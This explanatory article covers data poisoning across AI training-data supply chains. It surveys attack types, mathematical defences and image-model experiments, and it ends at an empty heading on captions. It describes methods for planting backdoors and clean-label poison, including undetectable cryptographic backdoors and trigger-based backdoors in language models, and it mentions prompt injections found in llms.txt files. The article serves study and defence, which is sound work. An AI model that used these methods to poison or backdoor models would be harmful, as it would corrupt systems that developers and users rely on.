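# Data poisoning when one party gathers the training data and another trains the model

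## Who gathers training data, who trains on it, and what poisoning is

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data so that a machine-learning model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. Such a model learns its behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of internal numbers, until the model's outputs fit the examples. Anyone who can add or change examples therefore has some influence over the model, even without access to the developer's computers.

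Early developers mostly collected their own examples. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this changed over about two decades. Open datasets such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, saved researchers the cost of collecting their own. Paid services such as Mechanical Turk took over labelling, and after 2022 many firms stopped building models from scratch and adapted general-purpose ones. Hopkins and colleagues consider the split mostly good because specialists do the work more cheaply. But as a result, many developers train on data whose authors they know nothing about.

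### Four roles

Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, sort the parties who handle data into four roles:

- Data creators write, photograph, label or record an item.
- Data hosts store the item and serve it, often without knowing that it belongs to a dataset.
- Data aggregators decide which items form a dataset. They may or may not store the items themselves.
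- Data users choose a dataset and train on it. "Model developer" is the plainer name.

One organisation can fill all four roles. Someone who takes photographs, labels them and puts the collection on a personal website is its creator, host and aggregator, so a developer who uses the collection knows whom to ask about it. With web-scale datasets, different parties fill these roles.

### One web page on its way into a model

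Suppose a hobbyist writes a page about beekeeping and a hosting company serves it. The hobbyist can change the text at any time. So can the company, anyone who steals the password, and whoever buys the web address after the hobbyist stops paying for it. The hobbyist and the company know where the text came from, but a visitor sees an address and perhaps a name.

Common Crawl, a foundation that has scanned the public web and published the results since 2008, may then fetch the page. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) describes a crawl that ran from 7 to 20 August and took in 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. The archive keeps the page as it was when fetched. The hobbyist can still edit the live page, but the edit can appear only in later crawls, and only Common Crawl can alter the archived copy.

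Anyone can still see the page's address at this stage, because each release includes an index of addresses. The fullest files, in the WARC format, also hold the original markup and extensive metadata. Many developers prefer the smaller WET files, which hold plain text, because these take less processing, according to *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), an account of building an Arabic language model. But without the markup, anyone checking the page will find it harder to separate the hobbyist's article from a stranger's comment underneath it.

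Paris et al. (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, list nine datasets built on this archive and add that the web portions of the training data for GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM are also based on it. Only part of the archive is usable text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that 58 per cent of captures yield at least 500 characters of clean text.

A curation pipeline then turns the archive into a dataset by extracting text, filtering it and removing duplicates. Sometimes a separate aggregator runs the pipeline. *FineWeb2* (2025), for example, documents one that starts from nearly 100 crawls and prepares the text in languages other than English for others to train on. Sometimes the model's developer runs it, as the Allen Institute for AI did for its open language model Olmo 3. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the developers began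 with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. Filters for blocklisted addresses, length, odd symbols, repetition, stock spam phrases and language left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. A further pass cut repeated passages out of the remaining documents. Classifiers then scored each page for topic and quality, and the developers dropped low-scoring pages and repeated some of the best up to seven times. The final mix held 3.15 billion web documents, about one for every eighty at the start, although the starting figure includes many repeat captures of the same page.

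None of these steps checks who wrote a page or whether it is true, but some would affect an attacker. The pipeline reduces a thousand identical poisoned pages to one, so the attacker has to vary them. It keeps the most recently crawled page from each group of near-copies, so a slightly altered copy of the beekeeping page, posted later on another site, could displace the original. A poisoned page with a high quality score could also enter the training mix several times. These effects are inferred from the published rules, not observed in an attack.

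The hobbyist no longer controls the copy. The aggregator can delete, trim or repeat it, and a later reader can trace it only if the aggregator kept the address with the text. Aggregators also take data from one another. The scientific papers from the arXiv repository in Olmo 3's mix came from the dataset Proof-Pile-2, whose makers had taken them from another dataset, RedPajama.

After training, it is hard to separate what each piece of data contributed to the model, which Hopkins and colleagues compare to a blended soup. Ettinger and colleagues published their data along with their model, so an outsider can at least search the data for the beekeeping page. If a dataset is closed, only the developer can do that, and only if the developer kept the records.

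### Links or copies

The beekeeping page was part of a snapshot dataset, a stored copy of content as it stood at a given time. Many image collections are index datasets, which list web addresses with labels or captions. Each developer downloads the images from those addresses later. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call snapshot datasets "centralized" and index datasets "distributed". Their example of an index is LAION-5B, which pairs five billion image addresses with captions and points to several hundred terabytes of pictures.

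Aggregators publish links because storing and serving that many pictures costs too much, and because distributing copies raises privacy and copyright objections. A list of links avoids these problems, or at least passes them on to whoever downloads the pictures.

An index is a set of pairs (url_i, c_i), where url_i is the address of item i and c_i is its caption or label. The aggregator collects the item at time t_i, and a developer downloads it at some later time t_i′. By then the picture at that address may have changed, even though the caption in the index is the same. An aggregator can let developers detect such changes by adding a cryptographic hash to each entry, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if any bit of the file changes. The developer then discards any picture that doesn't match its hash, including pictures that a website has harmlessly resized.

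A snapshot has no such gap, since every developer receives the same copy. But if a page contains a vandal's edit when it is copied, the edit stays in the snapshot even after a moderator removes it from the live page.

### Pretraining and post-training

Language models learn in stages, and different people supply the data for each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in general text. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from Common Crawl. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and on pairs of better and worse answers, and by rewarding it for outputs that pass a check.

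Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, and much of it does not come from the open web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often gather this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. It adds that there has been less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to tamper with web data. Some of Olmo 3's post-training examples are synthetic, so the data creator can also be another model.

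### What attackers aim for

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes three aims of poisoning. If the model reads road signs, an indiscriminate attack tries to make it misread signs in general. A targeted attack tries to make it misread a particular photograph, or a small chosen set, without affecting how it reads the rest. A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a signal chosen by the attacker. For example, the model might read stop signs correctly unless they have a certain sticker on them.

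Indiscriminate damage tends to show up when the developer measures accuracy, but a backdoor may not, because ordinary test images lack the sticker that triggers it. Triggers for language models can be even harder to guess. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists particular words, whole sentences and writing styles among them.

Attacks also differ in what a human checker would notice. In a label-flip attack, the attacker gives an unchanged picture a wrong label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes the item itself, often too slightly to see, and every altered item still has a label that looks correct to a person. The clean-label condition matters when someone other than the attacker assigns or reviews the labels. It fits pretraining text less well, since that text has no separate label to inspect.

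Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, say that researchers use this vocabulary loosely. Some papers call an attack "stealthy" because the poisoned items are hard to detect, and others because there are few of them. The review also distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model. It also describes poisoning by deletion, a neglected type of attack in which the attacker removes items instead of adding them.

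### Two ways to count poison, and one way to score it

Let D be the clean data and D_p the poisoned items. The developer trains on D′ = D ∪ D_p. The number of poisoned items is |D_p|, and the poisoning rate is |D_p| / |D′|, the fraction of training items that are poisoned. For text, researchers often report the fraction of tokens instead.

A fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of a larger dataset. Souly and colleagues planted 250 documents, averaging 1,680 tokens each, in the training data of models of several sizes. Those 420,000 poisoned tokens made up 0.0035 per cent of the training data for their smallest model, which had 600 million parameters, and 0.00016 per cent for their largest, which had 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens. If an attack on the largest model needed the 0.1 per cent rate that earlier work had assumed, the attacker would have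 to plant about 155,000 documents of that length. The attacker's effort depends on the number of documents, so a study that reports only a percentage can make an attack look easy or hopeless depending on the size of the dataset.

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the planted behaviour appears. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, the trigger was meant to make a model switch from English to German, and the success rate was the percentage of triggered outputs that switched. They also measured how often the model stayed in English without the trigger, and how often it did so when given a similar but different phrase. Without such controls, a high score could come from a model that switches language whether or not the trigger is present.

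### Prompt injection and honest mistakes

Fendley and colleagues count only attacks on training or fine-tuning as poisoning. In prompt injection, which happens after training, the attacker puts instructions into something the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The model's parameters do not change, and the effect normally ends once the text is no longer in the input.

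A prompt injection can also end up in training data. Site owners publish llms.txt files for language models to read. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 of these files from its July 2026 crawl and found prompt injections in a few of them. Whoever wrote the injections presumably meant them for models visiting the sites, but the files are now in an archive from which developers take training data.

Bad data also arises without an attacker, for example when a caption is wrong, a page goes out of date, or a site owner reuses an old address for a different picture. Carlini and colleagues note that large models tolerate a lot of random error, but that a minuscule amount of adversarial error can produce specific mistakes. A plausible reason is that random errors push the model in many directions and partly cancel, while an attacker's items all push it in the same direction. Accidental errors and poisoning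 differ in intent, which a file seldom reveals, so a developer who finds a picture that no longer matches its caption may be unable to tell whether someone swapped it to cause harm.

### Who could check, and who gets hurt

The party best placed to check an item is often not the party that a bad item harms. A host may have a page's edit history and the account that made the change, but it may not know that the page is in a dataset, and it loses nothing if a model trained on the page misbehaves. The aggregator could have recorded a hash of the item when it entered the collection. The developer has more reason to care, but receives billions of items at once with little more than an address attached to each. Hopkins and colleagues, who model these chains formally, write that a participant typically knows its direct suppliers and perhaps their suppliers, but not the whole graph.

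The people who use the model are further removed from its training data. Sheh and Geappen imagine a hospital buying a chatbot to advise its doctors. The hospital deals with the firm that configures the chatbot, and that firm deals with the model's vendor. In their judgement, most vendors allow little or no tracing beyond that point. They argue that end-users tend to be the most exposed to risk and the least informed about it. They base this on comparison with other industries, such as food before its suppliers had to keep batch records, rather than on measurement. The argument also applies less to a developer who runs its own crawl or writes its own examples. When one party gathers the data and another trains on it, who should have checked the data is a legal question.

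### What different kinds of evidence can settle

A mathematical proof can cover every attack below a stated size, including attacks nobody has thought of, but only under assumptions about the data and the learner that a real pipeline may not meet.

Experiments show whether a given attack works on a given model in a laboratory. They usually assume that the attacker can already put data in the training set. Carlini and colleagues criticised a very large literature for this assumption and asked how an outsider would get the poison in. Measurements of live datasets answer that question, but they do not show that a model trained on the poisoned data would misbehave, or that anyone has tried such an attack. Tests of defences have the same limits as the experiments they imitate. Audits, interviews and legal texts are evidence on whether anyone could trace an item of data and who would be accountable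 for it.

Published accounts seem to disagree about whether poisoning happens in practice. Cinà and colleagues wrote that it already does, citing Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned offensive statements from its users, and extremists who mislabelled pictures of portable ovens to corrupt Google's image search. A year later, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. Both can be right, since neither example involved planting items in a published web-scale training set. The short list of reported cases does not show that attacks are rare, because a backdoor that works as intended has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger.

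## Mathematical results on learning from corrupted data

In 1985 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant extended his mathematical model of learning from examples to include wrong examples. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, then asked how many wrong examples a learner could withstand if an adversary chose them. Their learner has to find a rule that sorts items into two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Each example is genuine with probability 1 − b and otherwise can be anything the adversary chooses. The adversary knows the true rule and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power.

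### A floor under average error

If an adversary controls a fraction b of the training examples, no learner can guarantee an error rate below b/(1 − b) on any nontrivial problem, however much data or computing power it has. When b is 1 per cent, this minimum is 0.01/0.99, or about 1.01 per cent.

The proof constructs two situations that the learner cannot tell apart. Suppose there are four types of message, A, B, C and D. Type B is always spam and type D is always legitimate. In the first situation, A is spam and C is legitimate. In the second, A is legitimate and C is spam.

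In the first situation, 98 of every 99 genuine spam messages are of type B and one is of type A. The adversary fills its 1 per cent of the spam examples with type C messages, falsely labelled as spam. The learner therefore sees spam that is 98 per cent B, 1 per cent A and 1 per cent C. In the second situation, the rare genuine spam is of type C and the adversary adds A, which gives the same percentages. The adversary does the same with the legitimate mail. The learner cannot tell which situation it is in, so any decision about A will be wrong in one of them, where it will misclassify one in 99 messages of a class. "Nontrivial" means only that the problem allows two rival rules and four items that relate to them in this way.

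A learner can get fairly close to this floor. Kearns and Li show that, for finite sets of candidate rules, a learner with unlimited computing time can reach any error rate above 4b.

Random mistakes do much less harm than adversarial corruption. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient learners can reach arbitrarily high accuracy even when random errors flip nearly half the labels, but under several adversarial models the error essentially cannot fall below the share of corrupted examples.

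The bound is of little use against a backdoor because it concerns error averaged over ordinary inputs. Kearns and Li point out that a learner can ignore very rare examples because they add negligible error, and a trigger is designed to be very rare. If one ordinary photograph in a million contains the attacker's sticker, misclassifying all such photographs lowers a model's accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points. If b is the share of training tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, the floor on error for their largest model is about 0.00016 per cent, which is compatible with a backdoor that works every time.

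### Training many models and taking a vote

A developer worried about backdoors needs a guarantee for the particular input the model is given, since that input may contain a trigger. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides one that holds whatever the poisoned examples look like.

The developer sorts the training examples into k groups with a hash function, which here means any fixed calculation on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder as the group number. Since an example's group depends only on that example, an attacker who adds one image cannot move any other image to a different group. The developer then trains one model on each group, fixing the order of the examples and the random numbers so that the same group always produces the same model. To classify a new image, the developer runs all k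 models and chooses the label predicted by the largest number of them.

Suppose 620 models vote for "stop sign" and 300 for the runner-up, "speed limit". Adding or removing one training example changes one group, and so at most one model. In the worst case that model switches from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which cuts the lead by two. The lead is 320, so after 160 such changes the vote is tied at 460 each. The certificate is half the lead:

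(620 − 300) / 2 = 160

If ties go to "stop sign", an attacker cannot change the answer by inserting or removing 160 or fewer examples. If ties go to "speed limit", the certified number is 159. Altering an image counts as both a removal and an insertion, because the altered image may land in another group, so the guarantee covers only about 80 altered images.

The developer can calculate the certificate without knowing whether the data is clean. If the attacker made no more changes than the certificate allows, the models would have given the same answer without the attack, even on an input that contains the trigger. The answer can still be wrong, since models trained on clean data may also misread a stop sign with a sticker on it.

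The certificate can never exceed k/2, so strong protection takes many models, and each of them then learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured the cost on three image collections:

| Training data | Models (k) | Accuracy without an attack | Changes at which half the test images are still certified and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
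| CIFAR-10, 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB, 39,209 German traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

Digits are easy enough to learn from 20 or 50 images, but photographs are harder. With 1,000 groups, each CIFAR-10 model is trained on about 50 pictures and is right 23 per cent of the time on its own. The 1,200 digit models took about 20 seconds each to train, or between six and seven hours in all on one graphics processor.

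The method is impractical for a large language model. A certificate against 250 poisoned documents needs about 500 models, even if they all agree. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, which would leave 520 million for each of the 500. Total training computation might not rise much, because each model trains on so little data, but the developer would end up with 500 poor models and have to run all of them to generate each token. The theorem also covers only a single choice from a fixed list of labels. A language model makes hundreds of choices in a row, each from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, and one changed token can alter everything after it.

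An attacker's page may also cause more than one change. Under Olmo 3's rule for near-copies, a new page that displaces an older one would count as two changes, an insertion and a removal.

Protection is much easier if the attacker controls only the labels, as when a developer collects photographs and pays a contractor to label them. A variant for this case has every model learn general visual features from all the photographs, without labels, and then use only the labels from its own group. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi kept 89.02 per cent accuracy and certified half the test images against 392 changed labels. The guarantee does not hold if the contractor can also add or swap photographs.

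There may be no general defence much better than partition voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the amount of poisoned data that any defence can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, partition voting comes within a constant factor of that limit, as long as the voting models learn from as little data as possible.

### Limiting each example's influence with noise

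Differential privacy is a property of training methods that researchers originally defined to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. The developer adds random noise so that no single record has much effect on the resulting model. A method is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one item, and any set S of possible models,

P(training on D′ gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D gives a model in S).

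Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, use differential privacy as a defence against poisoning. An attacker who changes one item multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, so an attacker who changes m items multiplies it by at most e^(mε). A smaller ε gives stronger protection but usually requires more noise.

Suppose that training on clean data would by chance produce a model that obeys a certain trigger one time in 1,000. With ε = 0.1, an attacker who changes 10 items can multiply that probability by at most e^1, or about 2.7, to 0.27 per cent. At 70 items the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer guarantees any protection, and at 250 items the factor is e^25, or about 72 billion. To get the same protection against 250 changes as against 10, the developer would need ε = 0.004.

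An attack can fail even when the bound guarantees nothing. Ma and colleagues wrote attacks against several simple private learners, and all of them achieved less than the bound allows. One attack targeted a model trained with ε = 0.1 on the records of 310 orthopaedic patients. It altered up to 100 records and pushed the model towards classing a small cluster of abnormal spines as normal. Ma and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because the bound does not account for how a particular learner works and because better attacks may exist.

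Developers of neural networks mostly use a weaker version of the guarantee. According to *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020), the most prominent method is DP-SGD, which caps the influence of each example on each training step and then adds noise. DP-SGD satisfies the inequality above only when a small probability, δ, is added to the right-hand side. Ma and colleagues show that, with δ added, the theory no longer rules out that an attacker could reach the target exactly with a finite number of changes.

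### Measuring an attack by its dates

The guarantees from partition voting and differential privacy cover only a limited number of poisoned items, but someone who can post one page can often post thousands. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) therefore measures an attack by time. Each item has a "birth date", the time it became available for collection. The earliness of an attack is the time from the first poisoned item to the end of data collection, and its duration is the time from the first poisoned item to the last. If collection ends in December and the attacker posts poison in October and November, the earliness is three months and the duration is two, counting whole months.

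Their defence trains one model on each month's data and takes a vote among, say, the latest 24. If the attack began no more than five months ago, the 19 older models are unaffected. If 14 of those label a headline "politics" and four label it "travel", "politics" still wins by 14 to 9 when all five recent models switch to "travel". This holds however many items the attacker posted in those five months. A limit on the attack's duration works similarly, but the developer has to allow for an attack in any part of the two years.

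Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published between 2012 and 2017, in 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, a sizeable share of the test headlines had guarantees against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The guarantees do not cover a long-running attack that starts early enough. Even without an attack, a single model trained on the latest month classified only 54 per cent of headlines correctly. The method needs only one new training run a month, because the developer can reuse the older models.

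The proof assumes that attackers cannot set birth dates directly. HuffPost's archive fits this assumption well, since an outsider might submit a poisoned headline but could not backdate it. For other data, Wang and Feizi suggest using a company's own records of when users created items, upload dates shown on websites, or the date a collector first saw each item. Upload dates are a weak choice on the open web because whoever controls a site can put any date on a page. A first-seen date is harder to forge, but it has to come from someone who was collecting at the time.

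In an index dataset, an aggregator might list a picture's address in 2022, an attacker might buy the expired address and replace the picture in 2025, and a developer might download the replacement in 2026. If the developer uses the date in the index, the poison appears to be four years old and is grouped with data from before the attack. If the developer uses the download date, every picture has almost the same date, so there are no earlier months to protect the vote. The aggregator could have prevented both problems by storing a hash of the original picture along with its date.

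The same Olmo 3 rule would also break the assumption, since a page posted today could remove one that a crawler first saw years ago. Keeping the earliest copy would avoid this, but a developer who receives a finished dataset usually cannot check its dates, and a dishonest aggregator could backdate a whole batch of poison. The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the aggregator's records, unless the developer or another trusted party collected the same items at the time.

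### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The defences above assume that the developer trains honestly on data that may be bad. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest developer instead. In its example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model that approves loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

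One of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The firm builds a signature checker into the model, which overrides the model's answer when an application contains a valid signature. They prove that no efficient test can find any input on which the altered model differs from the original, assuming that one-way functions exist. Much of cryptography depends on these functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Someone who inspected the model's internals might still notice the checker.

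Another construction hides the backdoor from inspectors who have all the model's parameters and its training data. It works for a simple kind of network in which the first layer is made of random numbers and only the last layer is trained. The firm draws those numbers from a distribution that looks ordinary but contains a secret pattern. Adding the secret pattern to an application reverses the model's decision. Detecting the pattern would require an efficient solution to certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that ordinary networks receive.

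In this second construction, the firm runs the agreed training method on the bank's own data and tampers only with the random numbers, so even a perfect record of where the data came from would not reveal the backdoor. Developers who adapt a general-purpose model that another company trained face the same risk as the bank, however carefully they choose their own data.

A malicious data supplier has less power than the firm that trains the model. The supplier cannot add a signature checker to the model or choose its random numbers, so neither proof applies. Goldwasser and colleagues say that backdoors planted through data would probably be detectable, but they base this on existing detection methods and do not prove it.

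Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a supplier cannot plant a backdoor whose secret rule for what counts as a trigger is too hard for a defender to learn. The result assumes that the rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If the attack works, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without, could run the same procedure and learn it too.

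Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on whether the number in a secret position was large. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and defenders given equivalent examples reconstructed it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both sides scored about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The attacker's models had largely memorised their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

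The result depends on the defender having examples of the trigger, which defenders usually lack. Kaneko also tried to obtain them by searching the poisoned model for likely triggers. In this experiment, the backdoor required several strings to appear together. The search produced good enough examples for up to eight strings, but some runs failed at nine and most failed at ten. The search also relied on knowing the attacker's chosen output, which a real defender may not know.

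Other recent results on hidden backdoors concern attackers with more control than a data supplier has. According to Kaneko, Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic functions directly into a language model's parameters, and Christiano and colleagues (2025) proved that some backdoors defeat every efficient defence when the attacker chooses the model's whole function. Kaneko's own proof does not rule out cryptographic hiding by a supplier who carefully adjusts the poisoned items themselves against a secret key instead of relying on the labels, though Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved this.

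## Experiments on image models

The theorems do not establish whether poisoning works on an ordinary neural network trained in the usual way. Most of the main attack types come from experiments on image classifiers. The attacker had a great deal of control in the early experiments and gradually less in later ones.

### A sticker on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a backdoor triggered by a sticker in *BadNets*. They took a collection of 8,612 images of American traffic signs and pasted a small picture of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower onto copies of some stop signs. They labelled these copies "speed limit" and trained a sign detector on the whole collection. Depending on the sticker, the detector classified 90 to 94 per cent of stickered stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 87 to 90 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for a detector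 trained only on unaltered images. They also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified the sign as a speed limit with 95 per cent confidence.

The attack works because every stop sign with a sticker in the training data has the attacker's label, so the sticker reliably predicts that label. In one backdoored network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of internal units that responded only when the sticker was present. The backdoor also partly survived retraining. When they retrained a poisoned detector of American signs on clean images of Swedish signs, it classified 74.9 per cent of ordinary signs correctly but only 61.6 per cent of those with the sticker.

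The attacker in these experiments is a firm that trains the model for a customer, rather than a data supplier. It can change the training settings, which Gu and colleagues sometimes had to do in a parallel experiment on handwritten digits. They also used a lot of poisoned data in that experiment, and described 10 per cent of the training set as a low dose. The labels on the poisoned images are plainly wrong, so anyone who looked at a stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit" would see the problem.

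### Poison with correct labels

An aggregator might collect photographs from strangers and pay trusted people to label them. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) showed how an attacker could still poison the data without influencing the labels.

A neural network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer classifies the picture from that list. Pictures with similar features usually get the same answer, but they can look quite different to a person.

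Say the attacker wants the network to call one particular photograph of a fish a dog. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog and alters it slightly, so that it still looks like a dog but its features are close to those of the fish. In symbols, the poisoned picture p is the picture x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where t is the fish photograph, b is the original dog photograph and f gives the features of a picture. The first term pulls the features towards the fish. The second keeps the picture looking like the original dog, and β sets the balance between them.

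A labeller sees a dog in the poisoned picture and correctly labels it "dog", so a check of the labels finds nothing wrong. The picture's features, however, are those of a fish. Training the network to classify it as a dog moves the boundary between the two classes, so that the fish photograph close to it in feature space is also classified as a dog. The attacker never alters the fish photograph and needs no trigger.

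Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network that others had already trained, retraining only its last layer on 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. They attacked 1,099 target photographs, using one poisoned picture for each, and succeeded every time. Average accuracy on other pictures fell by only 0.2 percentage points. But the test was easy for the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 training pictures, so it could fit every example, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100 per cent success rate is not generally possible.

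The attack became much harder when every layer was retrained. The network changed its features to separate the poisoned picture from the target, so one poisoned picture was not enough. The attack needed about 50, each with an overlay of the target at up to 30 per cent opacity, to succeed about 60 per cent of the time in a task with birds and dogs.

They also assumed that the attacker knows the network and its parameters. That is plausible when a developer adapts a popular public model, but not when the developer trains a private one. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu et al., 2019) therefore introduced an attack for unknown networks, which surrounds the target with several poisoned pictures in feature space.

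### Training from scratch

When a developer trains a model from random parameters, an attacker has no fixed features to exploit. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) reported the first successful clean-label attack in this setting, but the attack took too much computation for large datasets. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that needed less computation.

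Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, called the gradient. An attacker who could add a photograph of an otter labelled "dog" would push the parameters towards calling that otter a dog, but a labeller would notice the mistake. Geiping and colleagues instead alter real dog photographs slightly until their combined push points in nearly the same direction as the push from the mislabelled otter:

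gradient(otter, "dog") ≈ average gradient(altered dogs, "dog")

The model never sees the otter image in training, but the altered images change it in much the same way as the mislabelled otter would have. The attacker works out the alterations on an existing clean model and relies on the direction of that change being similar in the developer's model.

On ImageNet, which has more than a million training photographs, altering 0.05 per cent of them made a newly trained network misclassify the target 80 per cent of the time. No pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Preparing the poison took less than four hours on a graphics processor, and Geiping and colleagues estimate that the older method would have taken over 500 days.

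The figure of 0.05 per cent makes the attack sound easier than it is. All the altered pictures come from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so if the classes are about equal in size, they make up half of that class.

The result also depends on whether the attacker anticipates how the developer trains the model. Developers commonly crop, shift and flip training pictures at random. In a test on CIFAR-10, these changes cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 32.5 per cent, but the rate recovered to 91 per cent when the attacker simulated the same changes while preparing the poison. The attack was much weaker against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose workings the attacker could not see. Geiping and colleagues trained five models there on one poisoned version of ImageNet, with larger pixel changes. Only one model ranked the attacker's label first, though all five ranked it in their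 top five.

Differential privacy was also tested as a defence. Getting the attack's success rate below 15 per cent on CIFAR-10 lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

### The same test for every attack

By 2020 researchers had published many attacks with high success rates, but had tested them on different networks, with different amounts of poison and different limits on visible changes. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues reproduced several attacks under roughly their original conditions, then changed one condition at a time.

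The feature-matching attack of Shafahi and colleagues succeeded in 92 per cent of trials in the reproduction. The rate fell to 4 per cent on ResNet-18, a more widely used network, and to 7 per cent when the poisoned pictures had to stay within 8 levels of the originals. Some earlier poisoned pictures described as "clean" were visibly altered, and in one example a cat had become unrecognisable. Mirroring the target photograph also cut the rate to 7 per cent. An attacker who wants a camera to misread a physical object cannot control the angle or the light, so an attack that fails when the picture is mirrored would be of little use.

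Schwarzschild and colleagues then ran six attacks on a common benchmark, with randomly chosen targets and the limit of 8 levels. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Attack | Original conditions, reproduced | Last layer retrained, known network | Last layer retrained, unknown network | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching, Shafahi and colleagues | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.33 |
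| Surrounding the target, Zhu and colleagues | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.67 |
| Bullseye Polytope, a later attack of the same family | not run | 85 | 8.5 | 2.33 |
| Gradient matching, Geiping and colleagues | not run | not run | not run | 26 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.67 |

The low figures in the last column are a partly unfair measure of these attacks, because most were meant for networks that someone else had already trained. The drop for known networks is more informative, though it also depends on the amount of poison. The benchmark allowed 25 poisoned pictures among 2,500. With 250, the feature-matching attack's success rate returned to 93 per cent against a known network, but reached only 17 per cent against unknown ones.

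The ranking of the attacks also changed with dataset size. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 1 per cent while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate fell from 100 to 26 per cent for the attack by Zhu and colleagues, but rose from about 6 to 92 per cent for the clean-label backdoor.

A published success rate is best read as the result for one network, one training method and one set of targets. Tom Goldstein co-wrote the benchmark as well as the papers on feature matching and gradient matching, so the benchmark was not the work of hostile outsiders.

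### Captions that nobody checks

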